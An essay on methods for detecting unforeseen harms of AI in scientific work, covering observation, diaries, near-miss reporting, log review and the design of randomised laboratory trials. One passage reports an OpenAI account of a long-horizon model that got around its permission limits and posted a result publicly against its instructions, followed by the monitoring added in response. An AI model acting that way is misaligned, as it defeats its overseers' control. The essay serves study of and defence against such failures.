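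Even a perfect comparison of departments could miss a harm that spreads across a field. Suppose half the departments receive the agent and write 20 percent more papers, and the wait for a review grows from 10 weeks to 12. Departments without the agent wait longer too, so the comparison finds a gain in output and no difference in waiting times. Investigators would have to compare whole fields or journals to see the harm, but there are far fewer of these to randomise, and most already have many AI users. Peer review is easier to study, because a conference can randomly assign AI help to reviewers, and researchers have already run one such trial.

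Investigators can decide in advance which signs of harm to track in each field. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) suggests several. If review delays and citation errors grow while submissions rise, the field is probably producing papers faster than it can check them. If researchers who adopt AI advance faster while the range of topics shrinks, they may be benefiting in ways that harm the field. Stable correction rates and a steady range of topics would be good news. Investigators have to compare correction rates between papers of the same age, since newer papers have had less time to be corrected.

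## How can a study observe a harm nobody predicted?

Investigators who fix all their measures in advance can find only the harms they have already imagined. For example, a team that tracks only review delays and correction rates will not detect that nobody switches on a fan. Planting errors doesn't help either, because investigators can plant only the errors they have thought of. A study therefore also needs methods for recording what happens before investigators have decided what matters.

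When hospitals adopted electronic prescribing, in which doctors enter their orders on a computer, people expected it to make patients safer, but *Assessment of ePrescription quality* reports that such systems made some medication errors easier. *Perceptions and experiences of the implementation, management, use and optimisation* mentions that nurses and doctors interacted less and that staff found workarounds, using the software in ways its designers had not intended. A count of wrong doses would miss both effects. *Exploring Workarounds Related to Electronic Health Record System Usage* gives an example of a helpful workaround, which is to order a wrong drug on purpose because the software's warning then suggests the right one. An investigator with only the computer's records would count that order as a mistake.

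People can still foresee some harms by imagining them carefully. CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, brought together people from medicine, law and journalism to list possible harms of AI and write scenarios about them. CASMI's *AI Safety* fairly criticises technologists for using the difficulty of prediction as an excuse not to try. A technician at such a workshop might have mentioned the oven fan. But people find it hard to list their own habits, and the technician may never have thought of the fan as part of the job. A workshop takes only a few days, so investigators could hold one first, then use slower methods to look for what it missed.

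### A researcher in the laboratory

Ethnographers study a group by spending a long time among its members. The classic ethnography of scientists is *Laboratory Life* (1979) by Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar. Latour spent nearly two years in the 1970s at a Salk Institute laboratory that studied brain hormones, working part-time as a technician. The book describes how a conjecture becomes a fact as colleagues drop its qualifications one by one, until they use the claim without mentioning where it came from.

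An observer could follow an AI system's suggestion in the same way. Suppose a student says on Monday that, according to the chatbot, an odd band in the results might be a contaminant. At Thursday's meeting, everyone calls it "the contaminant", although nobody has tested for one. The chat log would contain only the original cautious suggestion, and the paper might contain only the conclusion. The observer's dated notes would show when people began treating the suggestion as fact and who was in the room.

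The main drawback of ethnography is the time it takes. Schwartz and colleagues point out that it is slower and more expensive than using existing data. An observer who spends 20 hours a week for six months with a group of 12 full-time scientists observes for 520 hours, while the group works about 12,500. If the observer follows one person at a time, they see about 4 percent of the work and have to rely on the scientists' accounts of the rest. Overnight runs are especially easy to miss.

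The observer's background also affects what they notice. Someone with no training in chemistry may watch a dangerous step without recognising it, while a trained chemist may share the group's habits and find nothing odd. Two observers with different backgrounds would miss less but cost twice as much. People may also behave more carefully at first when watched, though few can keep that up for six months. A study of one laboratory can show that a harm exists but not how common it is.

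### Work diaries

Diaries cover more people for less money. Each participant writes a few lines at the end of each day, answering open questions such as "What surprised you today?" and "What did you do differently because of the AI?" They answer before they know how their experiment will turn out. In an interview weeks later, a scientist whose experiment failed may remember having doubts that they did not have at the time.

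If 12 people each write in a diary for five minutes on 120 working days, they spend 120 hours in total. Entries tend to get shorter as the weeks pass. People also skip the busiest days, which may well be the days when something goes wrong, so investigators should ask about the gaps.

The more serious limit is that people write only about what they notice. The technician probably would not have written "I did not switch on the fan tonight", but could plausibly have written "The robot loads the oven now, so I left early". A reader who knew the oven might then have asked what else the technician used to do there.

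### Near misses and blame

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics in the United States have been able to report near misses to NASA instead of the aviation regulator. NASA's analysts remove the names. The regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly, unless there was an accident or a crime. People describe what happened in their own words, so the analysts can learn about hazards that nobody had thought to list on a form.

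A laboratory could collect such reports fairly cheaply. One might read, "I found the oven hot and the fan off this morning." The form should also have a field for the source of the procedure. Without it, a reader may blame a careless operator and never learn that software wrote the instructions.

Hospitals have already used incident reports to look for unexpected effects of new software. In *Does the implementation of an electronic prescribing system create unintended medication errors?*, investigators took medication incidents from a hospital's existing risk-management system. They warned that staff may leave many incidents unreported, or may leave out of their reports what led up to an incident.

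Fear of blame probably keeps some people from reporting near misses. To report one, a doctoral student may have to admit using a chatbot that the university has not approved, and the supervisor who reads the report may also write the student's references. Aviation's solution suggests sending reports to someone outside the department, giving supervisors only summaries, and promising not to punish honest mistakes or the unapproved use behind them. Confidentiality needs limits, though, because someone has to fix an urgent hazard that could injure people, even if doing so reveals who reported it. Removing names also does little to hide who made a report in a group of five.

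The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with 40 reports a year may be safer than one with two, because its staff notice problems and are willing to report them.

### Screening reports for unusual combinations

Drug regulators receive too many reports of side effects to compare by reading, so they use statistics to find side effects that are reported unusually often with a particular drug. The same method could find incidents that are reported unusually often when scientists use AI.

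Suppose a group of universities has collected 2,000 near-miss reports, of which 200 mention a procedure written by AI. Ventilation problems appear in 12 of those 200 reports (6 percent) and in 27 of the other 1,800 (1.5 percent). Dividing one share by the other gives the *proportional reporting ratio*:

6% ÷ 1.5% = 4

This example easily meets a common rule of thumb in drug safety, which is to look more closely when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation.

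The ratio stays at about 4 even if AI users report only half of their near misses, provided that they leave out ventilation problems at the same rate as other problems. It is more sensitive to missing details. If the AI went unmentioned in half of the 200 reports, those reports would move into the comparison group and the ratio would fall to about 3.5. News of a fire linked to AI could raise the ratio, because people would start to report ventilation problems whenever AI was involved.

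The ratio does not show how often AI-written procedures cause ventilation problems, because nobody knows how many such procedures people followed safely. Screening a hundred kinds of incident will also produce some high ratios by chance. And the method works only once someone has sorted the reports into categories, but a new kind of harm has no category. Reports of it usually end up under "other", so somebody should read all the reports filed there in full.

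### What logs can reveal

Log traces cover every session, including the ones nobody thought worth mentioning. A program can flag unusual sessions, such as those in which an agent ran far longer than normal or opened files unrelated to its task. If it flags 1 percent of 50,000 sessions a year and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flagged session, the reviews take about 83 hours. But the request that led to the oven fire would have looked routine, so reviewers should also read a random sample. A sample of 200 has an 87 percent chance of including a problem that occurs in 1 percent of sessions, but only a 2 percent chance if the problem occurs in one session in 10,000.

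When OpenAI's own staff used a new model, the company found problems that its tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model that was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had already disproved a mathematical conjecture. Earlier models had usually stopped at limits on what they were allowed to do, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got around them. Once, it posted a research result publicly although its instructions restricted it to an internal channel. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other researchers had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

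OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step could look acceptable on its own. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

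This is a company's account of its own product, and it doesn't give the number of sessions or incidents, so nobody can calculate a rate. But OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the gaps in its own tests. It found the problems because it restricted access to the model and monitored its use. A laboratory that gives everyone a new agent on the same day and keeps no logs would probably learn about similar behaviour much later.

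### From an observation to a test

Suppose an observer notices that nobody has switched on the fan since the robot took over the oven. Someone should fix that immediately. The observer may also suspect that the problem is more general, and that when software converts a written procedure into machine instructions, it leaves out safety steps people used to do from habit.

An observer who notices a possible harm can't use the same notes to confirm it, because anyone who watches a laboratory for months will see some striking patterns by chance. If 20 unrelated patterns each had a 5 percent chance of appearing by luck, the chance of seeing at least one would be 64 percent. Researchers therefore need to write down a prediction in advance and test it in new laboratories.

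Investigators could film technicians carrying out 40 procedures by hand in other laboratories and list every safety step. The AI software would convert 20 of the procedures, chosen at random, from the written instructions, and engineers who program robots themselves would convert the other 20. Before any robot runs, someone who doesn't know who did each conversion would count the missing safety steps. If the software leaves out many more steps than the engineers, the AI is probably part of the problem. If both leave out the same number, the cause is more likely to be automation in general, and a better language model may not fix it.

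In a controlled study, investigators can also vary the quality of the AI's advice, which would be unethical with real patients. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses judged ten past intensive-care cases, with and without several kinds of AI help. With the most accurate AI predictions, participants were 53 to 67 percent better at telling emergencies from other cases than they were without AI. With the most misleading predictions, they were 96 to 120 percent worse, a drop that an average over all the cases could have hidden.

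The researchers developed the testing method themselves, and nearly all the participants were students, with no patient present. But the design would suit a laboratory, where chemists could judge whether past reactions were safe to leave overnight, with AI advice that investigators know to be right in some cases and wrong in others.

### NIST's three levels of testing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine tests of models with tests of how people use them, in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. *Model testing* uses scripted prompts to confirm what an application can do. In *red teaming*, people try to make it fail. *Field testing* examines how people ordinarily use it.

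*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The tasks were deliberately harmless. An application had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, plan meals around someone's diet, or plan a trip. Spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the red-teaming exercise, which was open to any adult living in the United States.

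*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports risk scores for three of the applications, with 10 as the highest possible risk. The scores are based on ratings from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers and on experts' annotations of 196 sessions.

| | Travel planner | Television assistant | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
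| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

The scores show how much the type of test can matter. The meal planner scored worst with scripted prompts and best with ordinary users, while the television assistant scored worst with ordinary users. The scores can't rank the applications, because each one did a different task.

Greenberg and colleagues offer several explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed problems that the experts spotted, the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. The prompts asked for variations on holiday hamburgers and hot dogs, including "the more raw, the better", whereas field testers planned meals of their own choosing. The score on scripted prompts also came from a small sample, and none of the scores is reported with a margin of error, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

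Field testers gave the television assistant a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers but 5 for being unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying. It may have avoided spoilers by telling people too little. If the testers had counted only spoilers, they would have judged the assistant a success.

The pilot was not really designed to find unpredicted harms. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the team selected impacts that could occur in many sectors, such as misinformation and flawed reasoning. NIST describes the field-testing conditions as "pseudo-real world". Field testers rated how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but they answered the questionnaire straight after the task, so they could not report whether they cooked it or what happened if they did.

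Even harms the team had defined in advance were hard to judge. In 111 of the 741 expert judgements in one set reported by NIST (2025), the annotators could not decide whether the application had broken its rules. The most useful question for finding new harms was probably whether red teamers had seen harmful outcomes outside the original scenario, with space to describe them. In a laboratory study, researchers could ask all participants that question, and ask again a week later.

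Kennedy and colleagues also describe a follow-up exercise in October 2024, in which red teamers tested office software and judged whether an existing list of risk categories was useful. This is a sensible way to find gaps in a list. But The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says the results of an ARIA exercise held that month have never been published. Investigators should settle who can publish the findings before they start, especially if the findings may embarrass a sponsor.

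### How many safe uses are enough?

Some harms are so rare that a study may see none at all. Suppose scientists use a tool 300 times and nothing goes wrong. If the true rate of harm is *p* per use, the chance of 300 safe uses in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

If a study observes no harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on the harm rate is about 3 divided by the number of uses. After 300 uses without harm, the tool could still cause harm as often as once in every 100 uses. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, investigators need about 30,000 uses without harm, or about 47,000 uses in total if they see one harm.

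The invented institute from earlier, with 10,000 uses a year, would need three years to reach 30,000 uses, and the developer would probably replace the model before then. Thirty similar institutes together could reach that number in about five weeks. But pooling their data makes sense only if they use the tool in similar ways, because 300 uses by one careful chemist are weak evidence about other users.

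Only uses that could cause the harm should count toward the upper bound. If 30 of the 300 uses involved heating a solvent, the upper bound for fires is about 10 percent of those 30 uses.

The calculation also assumes that observers would notice every harm. If they notice only half, the upper bound for the true rate doubles to about 2 percent. Nobody knows what share of unpredicted harms observers would notice, so the 1 percent bound is a best case. OpenAI's report of no serious problems in the weeks after it restored access is similarly hard to interpret without knowing how many sessions there were and how much the monitor could miss.

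### Accident records before AI

To show that AI has increased the number of accidents, investigators need to know how many happened without it. The records are poor, even for infections caught in laboratories. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes all earlier lists of such events as incomplete, partly because they rely on voluntary reports. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* cites a series of American studies that collected 4,079 reports of infections between 1935 and 1978. Pike, one of the researchers, claimed that only 64 percent of reports had been published. His total also excludes unreported infections, so the published share of all infections must be lower.

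*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a more recent count of 309 infections and escapes of pathogens between 2000 and 2021, of which 69.3 percent involved procedural errors by staff. Nobody can turn that count into a rate without knowing how many hours people worked with pathogens. The label "procedural error" can also end an inquiry too soon. An investigator could apply it to the oven fire and never ask why the procedure had changed.

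*Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections. Most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience with pathogens, so a study that watched only novices could miss many such incidents. If those nine were all the infections in Canada, there were about 1.5 a year. If AI doubled that rate, two years of national records would have only about a 40 percent chance of showing enough extra infections to rule out bad luck. A study would need separate records of fires and chemical burns, because these counts cover only pathogens.

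Investigators will usually have to collect their own baseline, and collecting it can change the numbers. Suppose a laboratory has 100 near misses every year and its staff report 20 of them. The laboratory then gets a new reporting form, a safety talk and an AI tool at the same time, and staff report 40. Reports have doubled, although the laboratory is no more dangerous. To avoid this, investigators should introduce the form several months before the tool and use the same form in laboratories that are not getting the tool.

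Investigators can estimate how many near misses go unreported by applying the earlier two-auditor calculation to an observer's notes and the staff's reports. If the observer sees 15 near misses and staff report three of them, the reporting rate is about 20 percent, so 20 staff reports would suggest about 100 near misses. With numbers this small, however, the true reporting rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent, and the total could be as low as 40 or more than 400. As with the auditors, the estimated total will also be too low if the observer and the staff notice the same conspicuous events.

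## How should such a study be designed?

Laboratories could receive a new AI assistant in random order, as in the earlier example of university departments. A university rarely gives every laboratory a new assistant on the same day anyway, because it has to train people and connect the software to instruments.

Medical researchers call a random-order rollout a stepped wedge trial. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, define it as a trial in which everyone receives the intervention by the end, in random order.

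### Forty laboratories in random order

Suppose 40 laboratories of about ten people each take part for 15 months. The assistant is an agent that reads a laboratory's files, writes protocols and code, and sends instructions to some of the instruments. An independent statistician draws the order, making sure each group has a similar mix of fields and current AI use.

| Group (10 laboratories each) | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | Months 13–15 |
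|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| B | No agent | No agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| C | No agent | No agent | No agent | Agent | Agent |
| D | No agent | No agent | No agent | No agent | Agent |

The "no agent" condition would still include other AI, because most scientists already use a chat assistant. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run trials of how AI affects human performance. The interviewees pointed out that people add language models to the tools they already have, so any measured effect is relative to those tools. The field study would therefore measure the effect of adding the agent to whatever each laboratory uses now. A laboratory that uses no AI would be hard to find and probably unusual in other ways.

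In months 7–9, half the laboratories have the agent and half don't, so investigators can compare the two groups over the same period. They can also compare each laboratory with its own past, but only if they allow for changes that affect all the laboratories. Suppose the error rate rises by one percentage point every three months in all 40 laboratories because of a new reporting rule, and the agent has no effect. Periods with the agent come six months later on average than periods without it, so a simple comparison would make the agent appear to raise the error rate by two points. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* reviewed ten published analyses and found that only six reported the trend over time and that one made no allowance for it.

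The staggered start also limits how long the comparison can last. Every laboratory has the agent by month 13, so the longest comparison is between group A after nine months of use and group D before it starts. Nine months is long enough for a technician to stop switching on a fan, but it may be too short to see whether doctoral students fail to learn a technique. Testing that would require some laboratories to agree to wait another year or two for the agent.

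People also join and leave over such a period. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports on a voluntary panel of students and staff at a German university. Its three waves, two to three months apart, had 21, 36 and 23 participants, as some people dropped out and others joined. A laboratory can stay in a trial when a student leaves, but researchers testing for lost skill have to follow the same person over time.

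### Why assign whole laboratories

Giving the agent to half the people in each laboratory and comparing them with their colleagues would be cheaper, but the agent could also affect the colleagues who don't have it. They share protocols and code with those who do, and they ask each other for help. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that this spillover is a particular risk in close groups such as laboratories and classrooms.

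Suppose the agent raises the share of outputs with a material error from 10 to 15 percent. If colleagues without the agent reuse its protocols and half of that rise spreads to them, their rate becomes 12.5 percent. The investigator then sees a difference of 2.5 points and concludes that the agent does half the damage it really does. Detecting that smaller difference would take about 3,000 outputs per group instead of 680. Assigning whole laboratories also requires more outputs, but only twice as many, as the calculation below shows, and it leaves the size of the effect intact.

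The other reason is that many emergent harms arise from the laboratory as a whole. In the oven fire, one person asked the assistant and another, a technician, stopped loading the oven. If an investigator had assigned the assistant to individuals, they would not have known which group to count the fire in.

Individual assignment works well when people work alone on separate tasks. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, had 101 physicians write management plans for real past consultation cases. Each physician did two cases with conventional resources, two with an AI assistant and two with any resource they liked. This design is efficient because each physician serves as their own comparison. It would not suit a study of skills, because scientists would keep what they learned from the assistant when they later worked without it.

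Some of the physicians never used the AI they had been offered, and some laboratories will probably ignore the agent. In the main analysis, investigators should still count those laboratories as having the agent. If they moved them to the other group, they would be comparing keen laboratories with reluctant ones. They can report results by actual use separately, as Wu and colleagues did.

### What to measure

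If a study measures many outcomes, one is likely to look alarming by chance, so investigators should name one main outcome in advance and measure few others.

| Where the harm appears | Outcome | How investigators measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Result (main outcome) | Share of outputs with a material error when the laboratory first relies on them | Outside auditors check 20 outputs per laboratory every three months |
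| Bench | Near misses per 1,000 hours of laboratory work | Confidential reports, with observers present on randomly chosen days |
| Person | Score on a standard task done without AI | The same people take a test at the start, in month 12 and at the end |
| Field | Manuscripts submitted, and follow-up experiments per manuscript | Dated laboratory records |

An output must be something that every laboratory produces whether or not it uses the agent, such as a protocol, an analysis script or a finished table. The main outcome counts only errors still uncaught when the laboratory acts on the output, so it reflects both how many errors people and software make and how many the laboratory finds. Auditors should not know which laboratory produced an output or when, although they may sometimes recognise the agent's style.

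The field outcomes can show whether using the agent leads laboratories to behave in ways that would cause harm if every laboratory did the same, such as submitting more papers with fewer checks. They can't show harm across a whole field, because 40 laboratories are too few to change it.

Investigators also need the open-ended methods from the previous section to find harms that are not on the list. An observer could spend time in one laboratory from each group, and everyone could keep a short diary for two weeks every three months. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends using the same instruments to collect data on harms in both conditions, so the observations and diaries, like the near-miss form, should start before the agent is introduced.

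### How many laboratories?

The calculation is simplest for two parallel groups, one with the agent throughout and one without. Investigators want an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in material errors from 10 to 15 percent, and a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The standard formula turns those two chances into the numbers 0.84 and 1.96:

Outputs per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

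This would be enough if every output came from a different laboratory. But outputs from one laboratory resemble each other, because the same people write and check them. The within-laboratory correlation measures this resemblance. A correlation of 0.05 sounds small, but it means that with an average error rate of 10 percent, a typical laboratory is about 7 points above or below the average. The twentieth output from a laboratory therefore tells investigators less than the first output from a new one. With 20 outputs per laboratory, the number needed grows by a factor called the design effect:

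Design effect = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

Outputs per group = 680 × 1.95 ≈ 1,330, or 67 laboratories

The trial needs 134 laboratories in total, or 67 per group. This number depends heavily on the correlation, which is a guess until someone measures it. At 0.01 the trial would need about 41 laboratories per group, and at 0.10 about 100. Checking more outputs per laboratory reduces the number of laboratories needed, but only up to a point. At a correlation of 0.05, a trial with fewer than about 35 laboratories per group could not reach its target even if auditors checked every output.

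When laboratories adopt AI at staggered times, investigators can compare each laboratory with itself, which removes lasting differences between careful and careless laboratories. But they also have to estimate the trend over time, and they can't compare groups in the first and last periods, when either none or all of the laboratories use AI. Whether staggering reduces the number of laboratories needed depends on how much auditors check in each period.

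| Design | Outputs checked per laboratory | Laboratories needed | Outputs checked in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parallel groups | 20 | 134 | 2,680 |
| Two parallel groups | 100 | 82 | 8,200 |
| Staggered, five periods | 20 (4 per period) | 164 | 3,280 |
| Staggered, five periods | 100 (20 per period) | 40 | 4,000 |

The figures for the staggered design are based on the assumptions that the agent has its full effect at once and that a careless laboratory stays equally careless, relative to the others, for 15 months. If outputs from the same laboratory in different periods have a correlation of 0.04 instead of 0.05, the trial needs 48 laboratories instead of 40. If errors increase only slowly, as people stop checking, it will need more than that.

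Two sets of recommendations would make the trial even larger. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about AI, because early false findings could mislead a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues would keep 0.05 but want a 95 percent chance of detecting a worrying effect, because they think overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Either change would raise the number of laboratories from 40 to 68, and both together would raise it to about 100. For a study of harm, increasing the chance of detection seems the better use of extra laboratories. A false alarm would probably lead to some unnecessary checking and another study, while a missed harm could spread to every laboratory that buys the agent.

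A trial of 40 laboratories could also provide some reassurance. If it found no difference, the 95 percent interval would run from a fall of about 3.5 points to a rise of about 3.5, which would exclude the five-point rise that worried investigators.

A smaller trial, with ten laboratories in each of two parallel groups and 20 outputs from each laboratory, would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the rise from 10 to 15 percent. If investigators observed exactly that rise, the confidence interval would run from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 14. They could reliably detect only a much larger effect, such as a rise to about 25 percent. They would still learn how long an audit takes, how much laboratories differ and whether anyone uses the agent, all of which they need to know to plan a larger trial. If several small trials used the same outcomes, researchers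 could later combine the results.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports a reproduction experiment with five evaluators and 20 papers. An AI agent saved enough time for the effect to be detected even in this small sample, but the sample was too small to show whether the benefit differed between fields. The experiment also had no answer key for judging whether the reproductions were correct. The five evaluators were co-authors of the paper, which is a reason for a larger trial to recruit people with no stake in the result.

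### A trial of AI feedback on 44,831 reviews

The closest large precedent comes from peer review. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The system read each review together with the paper and sent private suggestions to the reviewer. For example, if a reviewer had written that the experiments were unconvincing, the system might suggest specifying which experiments would convince them. Reviewers knew that the suggestions came from AI and could ignore them.

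Before reviewing began, the team randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would be selected for feedback. Reviewers wrote 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. The team selected 22,467 of the reviews, and 18,946 of those received feedback. The system classified most of the other selected reviews as already good enough, and the feedback it generated for the rest failed automated quality checks.

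Reviewers updated 26.6 percent of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 percent of those not selected for it. This comparison slightly favours the system because it leaves out selected reviews that needed no changes. But even if none of those had been updated, the rate among all selected reviews would be 22.4 percent, so the feedback clearly led people to revise. Being selected lengthened a review by about 14 words on average. The reviews that people updated grew by 80 words, but those reviewers may already have been more conscientious.

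The evidence that the reviews got better is weaker. Two researchers compared earlier and later versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the later version 89 percent of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues drew these from reviews where the reviewer had accepted more than 60 percent of the suggestions, so the result is little evidence about the average review. Papers with at least one selected review had an acceptance rate of 32.3 percent, against 30.8 percent for papers with none, and that difference could be due to chance.

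The main outcomes were how often reviewers revised their reviews, how much they wrote and how they responded to authors. A longer review isn't necessarily more accurate, and none of these outcomes measures how many errors reviewers caught in the papers or how often they followed bad suggestions. A future conference could measure this by including some papers with known errors, with their authors' agreement.

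The group in which half the reviews were selected is worth copying because it lets investigators measure spillover. They can compare its unselected reviews with reviews of papers where nobody received feedback. If the two sets differ, feedback to one reviewer has affected the others. A laboratory trial could do the same by giving the agent to half the staff in a few additional laboratories.

The conference could run such a large trial because every reviewer used the same website, which delivered the feedback and recorded the response. It cost about 50 cents per review. Laboratories have no such shared system, and someone has to judge each output by hand.

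### Consent and stopping rules

Delaying a useful tool to study it can be unfair to those who wait. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that when the main purpose is to measure an effect, researchers may delay the intervention only if they are genuinely unsure whether it helps. If an organisation is introducing it anyway and can't reach everyone at once, a staggered trial is a valid option.

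In a study of harm, the laboratories that get the agent first may be worse off. Randomizing the order in which laboratories get it is easiest to defend when the university had already decided to introduce the agent, because no laboratory then faces a risk it would otherwise have avoided. If the university would buy the agent only for the study, two parallel groups are better, because half the laboratories would never have to use it.

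A laboratory head who agrees to adopt the agent can't consent to research on behalf of everyone who works there. Each person should decide separately whether investigators may read their logs, test their skills and interview them. A doctoral student may find it hard to refuse a supervisor, so someone outside the department should ask for consent, and the supervisor should never learn who said no. An ethics review board at each university normally has to approve the plan or accept the decision of a lead board. Reviewers should also ask about people who never agreed to take part, such as a collaborator whose emails the agent reads or a patient whose data it analyses.

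The investigators also need to write stopping rules before the first laboratory starts. If the agent contributes to a serious injury, every laboratory should stop using the function involved until an independent committee has reviewed it. If an observer notices a hazard like the oven fan, the investigators should warn all the laboratories that day and record the date, even though the warning will reduce the harm they are trying to measure.

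Auditors will also find errors in work that a laboratory is about to publish, and they can't ethically keep quiet about them. They could wait until the laboratory first relies on an output, record any error in it, and then report the error to the laboratory. They should do this in laboratories with and without the agent, so that both receive the same help. If an error could hurt someone, they should report it as soon as they find it.

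Deciding whether to stop a trial because of its interim results is harder. If a committee checked the results after each of five periods and stopped whenever the difference was significant at the usual 5 percent level, it would stop about 14 percent of trials of a harmless agent. Committees therefore usually demand stronger evidence at early checks. They should also check whether more people drop out once they have the agent, since that can be a sign of harm.

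### Who holds the logs?

Logs of a working laboratory contain unpublished results, and a group could lose its priority or a patent if they leaked. Scientists who worry about this will probably turn the agent off for their most important work, which is the work investigators most need to observe.

Each obvious candidate to hold the logs has a conflict of interest. The AI company has a commercial interest in the findings. The university employs the participants and could use the logs to discipline them. The investigators may work in competing laboratories. *Studying People to Study AI* suggests that non-profit organisations could act as neutral intermediaries between companies and academic researchers. An intermediary could store the logs, remove names and let auditors read selected records on its own computers. The auditors would agree not to use or disclose what they learn. They need enough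 expertise to recognise a wrong concentration, but preferably should not be competing to publish on the same question.

Open-science rules, however, favor releasing the data, because other researchers can't check a study whose data they can't see. Investigators could publish each laboratory's error counts, along with the category and date of every error, but keep the underlying text private until the laboratory has published its own results. Even counts may identify a laboratory if it is the only one in the trial that works on fusion, so laboratories should see the dataset before its release.

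A trial across many universities is manageable if people have clear responsibilities. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) lists different people as leading the ethics protocol, the data audits and the AI platform. The platform ran in an environment that complied with US student-privacy law. An unpublished discovery may be harder to protect than student records, because removing a name does not hide the idea.

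One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that contracts can guarantee the right to publish, but a research team can demand less the more it needs the company's cooperation. Commercial or security concerns made three of the 16 studies they discussed unlikely ever to be published.

### Why few people run such studies

*Studying People to Study AI* reports a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviews with 17. Respondents rated from 0 to 4 how much various barriers had affected their own research with people. Lack of time scored 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. Ethics compliance scored only 1.0, although interviewees in companies and non-profits said their organisations often had no ethics board to approve a study.

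Studies of how people work with AI cost far more than computational studies. One interviewee had planned an experiment of the first kind that would have cost about $300,000, but lost the grant. Another said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. A third said that field studies depend on building partnerships and might take ten times as long for a smaller sample. The 40-laboratory trial would be expensive even by these standards. If each audit took an hour and cost $100, checking 4,000 outputs would cost $400,000, excluding the cost of observers, tests and the agent.

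Career pressures also matter for some researchers. Several interviewees described supervisors who discouraged research with people. One knew a colleague who wanted to give up large studies with people and return to benchmarks, which take a few months and reliably produce a result. Yet respondents in every discipline the survey compared wanted to do more research with people than they were doing, and they were more interested in field studies than in laboratory experiments.

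The survey recruited mainly through one conference, and people who dislike such research were probably less likely to answer. Its respondents also study AI, whereas a trial in laboratories needs chemists and biologists to let strangers audit their work. Nobody seems to have asked these scientists what would persuade them to agree. A laboratory head might reasonably want the group to gain something, and a free audit of its data could be a good incentive.

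### When a cheaper design is better

Companies and universities often introduce software in stages for practical reasons, and researchers can study these rollouts as natural experiments. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers rarely do this, although studying the rollouts costs little extra. If a university connects its buildings one by one as technicians become available, the order may have nothing to do with how careful the laboratories are. The comparison between laboratories is much weaker if the university starts with volunteers.

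A natural experiment is the better choice when the rollout has already begun, or when existing records contain the outcome. A university may have years of incident reports, reagent orders and manuscript submissions for hundreds of laboratories, far more than any trial could recruit. It probably has no record of uncaught errors or of who can still do an analysis without AI, and investigators can't collect that information retroactively. If they hear about a rollout early enough, they should ask the university to choose at random the order in which laboratories get access, which costs almost nothing.

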